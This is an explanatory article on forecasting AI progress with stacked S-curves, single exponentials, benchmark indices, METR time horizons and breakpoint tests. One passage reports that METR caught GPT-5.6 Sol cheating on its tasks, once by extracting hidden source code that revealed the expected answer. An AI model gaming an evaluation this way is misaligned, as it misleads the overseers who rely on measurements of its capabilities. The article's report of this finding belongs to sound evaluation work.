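# Regime-switching and stacked S-curve models of AI progress

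## What a stacked S-curve model is and what it competes with

A stacked S-curve model describes and forecasts technological progress by treating one long upward trend as a series of shorter ones. Each shorter trend has its own source of improvement, which grows quickly, reaches its limits and levels off before another takes over. Forecasters of artificial intelligence can also use a simpler model, the single exponential, which assumes that growth continues at a constant rate. The two can fit the same past data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ because the stacked model keeps rising only if a new source of improvement appears, while the single exponential has no term for such sources.

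### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Its value at time t is y(t) = y₀ · exp(gt), where y₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln(2)/g, so a quantity with a growth rate of 0.69 per year doubles about once a year. Charts of exponential growth usually use a log scale, on which equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100). An exponential is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Much of the appeal of an exponential model is that forecasting requires only two numbers, y₀ and g, and can be done by extending the line.

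Nothing grows like that for ever, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply while almost everyone is still uninfected, slow down as fewer people remain to catch the disease, and finally stop. The usual formula for growth of this kind is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches and never passes. The midpoint m is the date when the curve reaches half of K. It is also the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest. The rate r sets how quickly the curve rises from near zero to near K. Well before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately K · exp(r(t − m)), which is ordinary exponential growth at rate r. As the curve rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left under the ceiling. The growth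 rate is r(1 − y/K), so a curve at a tenth of its ceiling grows at 90% of its initial rate, and a curve at half its ceiling grows at half that rate.

(This is why early data say so little about the ceiling. A 10% drop in the growth rate is easy to lose in noise.)

A logistic curve with early growth rate r takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r, to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling K. This is because the ratio of progress made to progress remaining, y/(K − y), grows exponentially at rate r throughout, and it rises 81-fold over that range, from 1/9 to 9. A curve that starts out doubling every year therefore needs about 6.3 years. An exponential with the same start would make the same ninefold rise in y in half the time.

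On a log scale, a logistic curve is straight only in its left tail and then bends towards the horizontal, as Burg and Ausubel point out in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021). The sign of a driver running out on a log chart of AI progress is therefore a straight line that starts to flatten, rather than an S.

### Drivers

A driver is a source of improvement that sustains progress for a time. Two recent examples in AI are larger-scale pretraining and reasoning training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. For some years, developers improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text with more computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people date this "scaling era" from 2019. From late 2024, developers added reasoning training, which rewards a pretrained model for correctly solving problems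 whose answers a computer can check. This teaches the model to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought the method to the public.

A stacked model gives pretraining scale one S-curve and reasoning training another. Reasoning training works on top of a pretrained model, so the new driver builds on the old one rather than simply replacing it. The forecaster has to judge what counts as a driver. Someone else might split reasoning training in two, or count the use of software tools as a separate driver, and would get a different stack from the same history.

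A stack of S-curves can look like a single exponential, even though each curve flattens. Suppose a new driver arrives every four years and raises the ceiling to ten times its previous level. The combined curve then repeats the same shape every four years, ten times higher. This is exponential growth, apart from a ripple within each four-year period, as progress speeds up in the middle of a driver's life and slows near the changeover. With only a handful of noisy data points a year, the ripple can be very hard to see, and the data look like a straight line on a log scale with a doubling time of about 14 months.

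The rate r, which sets how steeply each driver climbs, affects the ripple but not the 14-month doubling time. The long-run slope depends only on the wait between drivers and the size of the step each one brings. If the wait grows to eight years, the doubling time rises to 29 months, even though each driver is as strong as before. If no new driver arrives, growth dies out. So if the stacked picture is right, the slope a forecaster reads off the chart mostly reflects how often new drivers have arrived.

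Particle accelerators are a real case of roughly this kind. Ekers writes in *Big and Small* that from 1930 onward, each accelerator technology gave exponential growth in energy up to a ceiling, when a new technology came in. The envelope, the line along the tops of these curves, is also exponential. It rose by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, doubling about every 1.8 years. Physicists call the chart the Livingston curve, and Ekers credits Enrico Fermi with presenting it first, in 1954.

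### The airspeed record, where no successor came

The record for the fastest aircraft began in much the same way. Propeller aircraft raised it from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939. By then piston engines were close to their limit, and 755 km/h remained the piston-engine record for thirty years. Turbojets took over after the war. A Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in November 1945, and a Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,332 km/h in May 1965. From 1906 to 1965 the record doubled about every nine years, through one complete change of technology.

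Then the speed record more or less stopped rising. In July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird raised it by 6%, to 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it in the fifty years since. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1965 would have expected more than twice that speed by 1976 and more than 300,000 km/h by now, several times Earth's escape velocity. The people involved did not see 1976 as the end of the trend. The pilot, Eldon Joersz, told Woolen, in *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*, that the crew had never thought much about how long the record would last.

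Astral Codex Ten uses this history as its example of stacked technologies, with "3-4 'generations'" of them, the last being ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. (A ramjet is a jet engine that compresses incoming air by its own forward speed, without a turbine.) However, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the entry for the flight in the records of the FAI, the international air sports federation, lists the engine as a turbojet. Both descriptions are partly right, because at top speed the SR-71's engine sent some of its air around the core and worked partly like a ramjet. The airspeed chart therefore has three generations or two, depending on how the engine is classified, and so does a model with one curve per generation.

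Some aircraft did fly faster than the SR-71. The X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, nine years before the SR-71's record flight, and an uncrewed NASA craft with a more advanced air-breathing engine reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards the record for crewed jets, and both had to be carried into the air by another aircraft. Astral Codex Ten attributes the stall to a lack of "economic/regulatory will" to build anything better. That seems right, and it matters for forecasting because a successor can exist in the laboratory for decades and never continue the trend if nobody wants it enough to pay for it. Whether the SR-71 had a successor also depends heavily on which aircraft the record-keepers agree to count, and AI forecasters have to make the same kind of choice.

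### Where the idea came from

Burg and Ausubel credit the hypothesis of linked S-curves to Richard Foster and Clayton Christensen, two writers on business strategy. Foster's *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) made the S-curve a standard tool for managers. Its horizontal axis is effort rather than time. Early research spending produces little progress, later spending produces much more, and spending near the limit produces little again. In an interview for Consulting Magazine's *guru built for destruction* (2008), Foster linked his book to Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), saying that Christensen had picked up the observation that industries change leaders during breaks between technologies. Both men mainly wanted to know which companies survive such a break, rather than when it will come. Predicting the date from a curve drawn against effort also requires a forecast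 of the effort.

The economist Robert Ayres addressed timing more directly. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) argued that technology advances through a series of barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough opens a new area of research, which yields large gains at first and then smaller ones, and progress slows until someone gets past the next barrier. Ayres held that these breakthroughs are not random and that informed people have foreseen most of them, but that their exact timing is very hard to predict. For example, seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, already knew that navigation at sea needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The solution was a spring-driven watch, but its timing depended on progress in steelmaking, because good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s.

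Ayres was arguing against a view he attributed to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose model makes the chance of a successful innovation depend on research spending and mostly ignores what came before. He objected that progress would then be much smoother than it is. The disagreement still matters for estimating the probability that another driver of AI progress will arrive, because that estimate depends on whether past arrivals are a fair sample of future ones.

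The inventor Ray Kurzweil used linked S-curves to argue for continued exponential growth. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted five "paradigms" in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve but also supplied better tools for building the next, and the money going into computing kept growing, so a new paradigm took over whenever the old one neared its limits. In his account, Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, was only the fifth paradigm, and he expected it to end by 2019 without ending the wider trend. His log chart of 49 machines curved upward because the doubling time shortened from three years before 1950 to two years and then to about one.

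The weak point is the word "whenever", because a successor may not arrive when the old technology stalls. Kurzweil relied on four transitions in computing, all successful, but fields tend to be chosen as examples because they have not stalled. Airspeed also grew roughly exponentially and went through a transition to a new technology, but then the growth stopped and no further transition followed. Feedback from better tools is a reason to expect successors, perhaps a good one in AI, where the tools can help with the research itself, but it doesn't show when they will arrive.

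### What the models have to beat

Three families of models are attempts to make the stacked picture precise. Sums or products of logistic curves combine one curve per driver, each with its own ceiling, rate and midpoint, into a single trend. Regime-switching models leave out the drivers, and the growth rate depends instead on an unobserved state that has some probability of changing in each period. Arrival-rate models assign the next driver's arrival a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it occurs given that it has not occurred yet.

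Simply extending the current trend competes with all of these models, and it has a decent record. Astral Codex Ten concedes that "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is true, but people who use it to predict when a trend will level off keep predicting it too early. UN demographers have repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Official energy outlooks made the same mistake with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted several curves to the best-known chart of AI progress, which tracks the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability), and forecast that it would flatten. The next model released beat the forecast. These errors seem to be more than bad luck, since *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on energy forecasting,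 identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves.

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, for someone who knows nothing about what lies behind a trend. Applied to seven years of AI scaling, the rule gives even odds of seven more. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The rule can also be applied to a single driver of the trend, such as reasoning training. That driver is about two years old at the end of 2026, so its chance of running out within two years is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. Both estimates can hold because the trend can continue after one driver runs out if another replaces it.

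That proviso is the difficulty with the approach. A single exponential has two parameters, and every past data point helps to pin them down. A stack has three per curve, and there are no data for a driver that has not arrived yet, so its ceiling, rate and midpoint have to be estimated from earlier arrivals, research budgets or somebody's judgement. If those estimates are poor, the stack may well forecast worse than the single exponential. In return, it can assign some probability to a plateau, such as the one in the airspeed record, which a single exponential cannot. The question is whether the added structure improves forecasts when nobody knows when the next driver will arrive.

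Comparing a stacked S-curve model with a single exponential takes several steps, and their order matters. A forecaster must first choose what to measure, either the time horizon or a capability index, which is one scale of ability estimated from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. The next step is to fit the best single exponential and test for breakpoints, the dates at which a trend's growth rate or level changes. Without that baseline, the forecaster can't tell whether a more complicated model is an improvement. The forecaster can then build the stack, estimate where the current curve will level off, and model the handoff, the period in which one driver takes over from another. Regime switching and arrival rates are used to model future drivers, and research effort may change how soon those drivers arrive. After combining these parts into a single forecast, the forecaster can run a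 hold-out test, which fits the stacked model and the exponential to the same earlier data and scores both on later data not used in the fitting.

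## Choosing a measure of progress and joining benchmarks into an index

The usual measure of an AI model is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. At either end, the scores can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Forecasters therefore either combine many benchmarks into a capability index or use the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Both measures depend on the same statistical method, and the choice of scale partly affects whether progress looks exponential on either one.

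### Why every percentage score levels off

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay on Substack, rightly objects to drawing exponential curves through benchmark scores, since no model can get more than 100% of the questions right. One such curve, drawn through five scores on a benchmark of professional work called GDPval, stood at 87% in early March 2026 and would pass 100% about six weeks later. An S-curve suits scores like these much better. But the essay then infers from the S-curve that AI itself is improving more slowly, which doesn't follow.

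Suppose that ability, written θ, rises at a perfectly steady rate g, so that θ(t) = θ₀ + gt. Suppose also that the chance of success on a benchmark depends on ability through the standard formula σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), b is the benchmark's difficulty and a says how sharply success rises with ability. The score over time is then

score(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ag(t − m))), with m = (b − θ₀)/g

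This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a rate of ag. The score levels off even though growth in ability never slows. The benchmark's designers set the ceiling when they defined full marks, so it is not evidence of the driver's own ceiling. The score would approach 100% whether a driver such as pretraining or reasoning training was nearly exhausted or had decades left, unless the driver stopped producing gains before models reached that score.

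A simple fix is to plot the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals a(θ − b) and is therefore linear in ability. On this scale, the step from 94% to 97% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%. If the log-odds curve flattens, that is some evidence of a real slowdown, except near the top, because many benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, scores level off at about 95% however good the models become. Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom, since blind guesses on four-option questions earn 25%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects one benchmark for both problems by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. On a four-option test with no errors in the answer key, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25)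 = 20%.

### Joining tests with item response theory

The formula σ(a(θ − b)) comes from item response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams in which different people answer different questions. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by exp(a), so a question with high discrimination separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it.

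AI models from different years are also tested on different benchmarks, because nobody runs the newest models on benchmarks from 2019, and models from 2019 would score zero on the newest ones. Item response theory can still put them all on one scale, as long as some models have been tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one. Suppose there are four AI models, released a year apart, and three benchmarks called Easy, Middle and Hard. A dash means that nobody ran that model on that benchmark.

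| AI model | Easy | Middle | Hard | Ability θ (to be found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 0 | 50% | – | – | 0 |
| B, year 1 | 73% | 12% | – | 1 |
| C, year 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2 |
| D, year 3 | – | 88% | 27% | 3 |

To set the scale, let Easy have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The log-odds of a score on Easy then equal the ability: 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

B and C also took Middle, where their log-odds are −2 and 0. They are one unit of ability apart and two units of log-odds apart, so Middle's discrimination is 2. C scored 50% on it, so its difficulty equals C's ability, 2. D scored 88%, which is log-odds of 2. Dividing that by the discrimination puts D one unit above Middle's difficulty, at 3, although D never took Easy. On Hard, C and D have log-odds of −2 and −1, which gives a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 4.

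Ability rises by exactly one unit a year across the four models. Under the formula, they would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on Easy, where progress seems to be slowing, and 2%, 5%, 12% and 27% on Hard, where it seems to be speeding up.

Setting Easy's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1 was a free choice. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved every discrimination. Any index of this kind therefore has an arbitrary zero and unit.

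### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full grid. There are some 250 abilities, difficulties and discriminations to estimate, or roughly one for every five scores, and no set of values reproduces all the scores exactly. A computer therefore looks for the values that minimize the total squared error plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it is reassuring that the estimated abilities of the leading models still rise in roughly a straight line over time.

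Standard item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's average score, because many benchmarks have no other published results. This let them cover many more tests, but it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding any questions.

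The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a continuously updated version of the same method, run by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, and on their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the differences between these scores are meaningful but their ratios aren't. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, and a percentage growth rate for the ECI has no fixed meaning. A forecaster fitting a logistic curve to the index also has to estimate the level from which the curve starts, because the index's zero can't be used as that level.

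Representing a model's skills with one number is a strong assumption, though it holds up better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explain 81% of the variation on average. The errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on the image-based GeoBench. The single number is thus a weighted average of skills, and the weights depend on which tests exist.

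This is a problem for a model of drivers, because a new driver may raise some skills much more than others. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on the ECI, on time horizons and on an index of mathematics tests, but not on an index built from WeirdML, where models get five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. Someone who had only WeirdML would have missed the shift from pretraining to reasoning training. A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, but when Hong (2026) tried them on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

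### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the time horizon a natural unit by timing how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated horizons in four steps.

They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt, and for 21 tasks without usable times the researchers estimated t themselves. Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times. Finally they fitted, for each model separately,

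p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is the item response formula again, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination, but here the difficulty comes from how long the task takes people rather than from the AI models' successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon.

The same fit gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

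METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new readings, explains that time horizons are measured in human hours and that AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work unattended. The 50% success rate applies across tasks rather than to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

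The unit also depends on whose time is measured. When METR tested a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If a factor like that is about the same at all task lengths, it shifts every reading together and doesn't change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single reading for a related reason, since an unusually easy batch of tasks would raise every model's reading.

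Timing people is expensive, and METR's original study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to predict human times from AI performance, criticizes METR's approach for needing a separate human study for each benchmark. A capability index doesn't need human times, so it can include a new benchmark as soon as enough models have been tested on it.

The curve-fitting can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula can account for failures on very easy tasks only by making the whole curve shallower, so removing those failures steepens the curve and makes it cross 50% at a shorter task length.

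### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log t with f(log t), where f is a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, so tasks of equal length needn't be equally hard.

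The estimated f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In METR's collection, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was just following noise by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight-line formula on all 12 accuracy measures. The advantage was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most individual models, it was too small to be sure of. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so current horizon estimates barely change.

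Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to minutes. After a simple stretch and shift, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to represent ability in the item-response sense well, although its labels in minutes are somewhat off in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so the trend comes from the data. But their reanalysis does cast doubt on the idea that a doubling of the horizon is the same amount of progress at every horizon length.

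### Shape depends on the scale

The four models in the worked example gain one unit of ability a year, so their ability plotted over time is a straight line. Taking the exponential of each ability, as one does to turn log hours into hours, gives 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which is exponential growth. Their scores on Easy level off. All three series come from the same facts and rank the models in the same order.

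A monotone rescaling, which is a change of scale that keeps the values in order, such as taking logs, can make any steadily rising series look straight, accelerating or flattening. The claims "AI progress is exponential" and "AI progress is saturating" therefore depend on the scale, and mean little unless the speaker names it. For example, a logistic curve with ceiling K becomes a straight line if one plots the log-odds of y/K, which moves the ceiling to infinity.

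(The main measures do at least agree with each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues found a correlation between their ability scores and the log of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, so a straight line on the index corresponds roughly to an exponential in hours.)

Some features survive a change of scale. A complete halt is a halt on every scale. A sharp breakpoint also survives, because if φ is a smooth rescaling, the slope of φ(y) is φ′(y) times the slope of y. Since φ′(y) is the same just before and just after the break, a slope that suddenly doubles on one scale suddenly doubles on all of them. A gradual bend, however, can appear on one scale and not on another. In principle this favours models with abrupt changes of regime over models that depend on a curve's gradual approach to its ceiling, but a few noisy readings a year seldom show whether a change was abrupt.

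A forecaster has to choose a scale, but can choose it for a reason and before seeing which model it favours. Hours of human work are a sensible choice if the question is which jobs AI can take on, though an index is better for covering skills beyond software. Either way, the stacked S-curves and the single exponential should be fitted and scored on the same scale, because scores on different scales can't be meaningfully compared.

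### How a false breakpoint arises

If C in the worked example had scored 91% on Easy instead of 88%, perhaps only by luck, its ability would be 2.3. B and C would then be 1.3 units apart, so Middle would seem less discriminating (about 1.5, down from 2), and D's lead over C would also grow to 1.3. The yearly gains would be 1, 1.3 and 1.3. Three extra percentage points on an old, easy test would thus produce a 30% acceleration with a specific start date, even though nothing about the later models had changed.

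The error spread because only B and C connect Easy to Middle. One lucky score would have little effect if twenty models connected them. If none did, the data could not determine the distance between the older and newer models, since adding any constant to the newer group's abilities and difficulties would leave every predicted score unchanged. Most fitting software includes a penalty and would still give an estimate, but that distance would depend entirely on the penalty. Ho and colleagues reduce the danger by leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Links are still likely to be weakest at the recent end, where the newest benchmarks have few good scores and their difficulties are the least certain and probably too high.

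Linking benchmarks well doesn't remove ordinary noise from the scores. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for a world in which ability rose at a constant rate, then searched those scores for accelerations using their own method. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Time horizons also combine different sets of tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, success rates jump at about one minute, where the set of very short tasks ends and the longer tasks begin. The oldest models have horizons below that point and recent models have horizons above it, so a change of slope there could come from the tasks. Kwa and colleagues refitted the 2023–2025 trend without the short tasks and found growth about 20% faster than the trend since 2019, which they considered close enough to count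 as agreement.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could create another apparent break. Suppose ability rises steadily, and the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes needs half as much ability as the next tenfold step. An accurately measured horizon would then double twice as fast below 30 minutes as above it, and the log chart would show a sharp slowdown at 30 minutes. A forecaster might well conclude that a driver of progress was running out, even though the measurement in minutes was accurate. The ability scale would show no break, because the slowdown comes only from converting ability into minutes.

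Mistakes in the analysis can also distort a measure of progress. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. This tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend look slightly steeper than it was. METR found that correcting the mistake cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

The best defence against these problems is to run some older AI models on the new benchmarks before joining the two series. It also helps to refit the index several times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. If a breakpoint vanishes when one benchmark is removed, that benchmark probably caused it.

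### The upper limit of METR's tasks

A task suite has a ceiling, just as a percentage score does. METR's 2025–26 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has no task longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, reached the limit of METR's task suite. METR put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom. That is 2.7 doublings, or most of a year's progress at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. METR added the estimate to its page on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A trend fit should treat such an estimate as a lower bound.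 Recording this model and stronger later ones at exactly 16 hours would create a false plateau caused by the suite's limit.

In June, the rule for counting successes affected the estimated time horizon even more than the shortage of long tasks did. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest.

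METR has since extended its tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are far longer than before and some call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did better on the longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

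That is roughly 40 hours, well beyond the longest task in the old suite. But the new tasks are also more open-ended, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond 30 hours. Another range where difficulty barely rises with human time would make horizons jump, while a range where it rises steeply would make them stall. To place the November figure on the same trend line as earlier ones, a forecaster needs horizons for several older models on the new tasks and should fit the trend to those.

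## Fitting a single exponential and testing for a change of trend

A single exponential is a straight line on a log scale, so fitting one is ordinary line-fitting. For time horizons, let y be the log to base 2 of the horizon, so that one unit of y is one doubling. The model is then

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

where b is the slope in doublings per year and e(t) is the gap between an AI model's horizon and the line. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. The doubling time in months is 12/b. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no log, because the leading models already rise along a roughly straight line on it.

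Most forecasters fit the line only to models that scored higher than every model released before them. They also have to choose a start date, and that choice can change the forecast a great deal.

Fitting a line assumes that any gap between a model and the line is temporary noise. If one model comes out a full doubling above the line, the forecast for the next model is still close to the line, as though the extra doubling would be lost. Technological gains are rarely lost this way, because a lab that has found a better training method will normally keep using it.

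### A random walk with drift

To let gains and setbacks persist, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the line with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n(t) with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a forecast starts from the latest observation and adds μ for every year ahead. Farmer and Lafond found this method more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially over short periods.

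The model also comes with a formula for how wrong it will be. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster because an error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extended. The factor in front accounts for K also being estimated. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead and 4.5K five years ahead. If K is half a doubling, a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 and a five-year forecast by a factor of 4.7.

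Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, making forecasts from past dates with only the data available at the time. They used the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. With m = 5, they could make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. They then rescaled the errors with a version of the formula in which each year's shock partly repeats in the next. The rescaled errors for different technologies and periods followed nearly the same distribution. The repetition makes errors larger, raising the typical five-year error by about 25% if half of each shock repeats.

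This random-walk baseline is harder to beat than a bare trend line. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in trend, so the hindcast errors include those the breaks caused. A random walk can also give a plateau some probability, which a bare line can't. Solar module prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

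There are two reasons to be careful about applying the result to AI. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it removes some of the cases in which progress failed, and a forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Second, AI is improving faster than anything in the sample, and faster technologies generally had larger shocks. The fastest of the 53 was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, and its yearly shocks were as large as its yearly trend.

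Knowing what drives a trend may not help much either. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production rather than time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with the random walk and found that the two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

### Tests for a breakpoint

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published the usual test for a break at a known date. Suppose a forecaster has 20 AI models and thinks the trend changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. One line through all 20 leaves squared errors that sum to 12. Separate lines before and after the date leave a sum of 8. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

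F = ((12 − 8)/2) / (8/(20 − 4)) = 4.0

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients (a second intercept and a second slope), and the 4 is the total number of coefficients. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level.

That threshold applies only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one is more likely to find a large F by chance. In the standard large-sample case, the 5% threshold then rises to nearly 6, so the same F of 4.0 is no longer significant. In 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error for each number of breaks, and tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than a search through random data would. It requires a minimum number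 of observations between breaks, often 15% of the record, so it can't place a break among the last two or three models, where forecasters most want to look.

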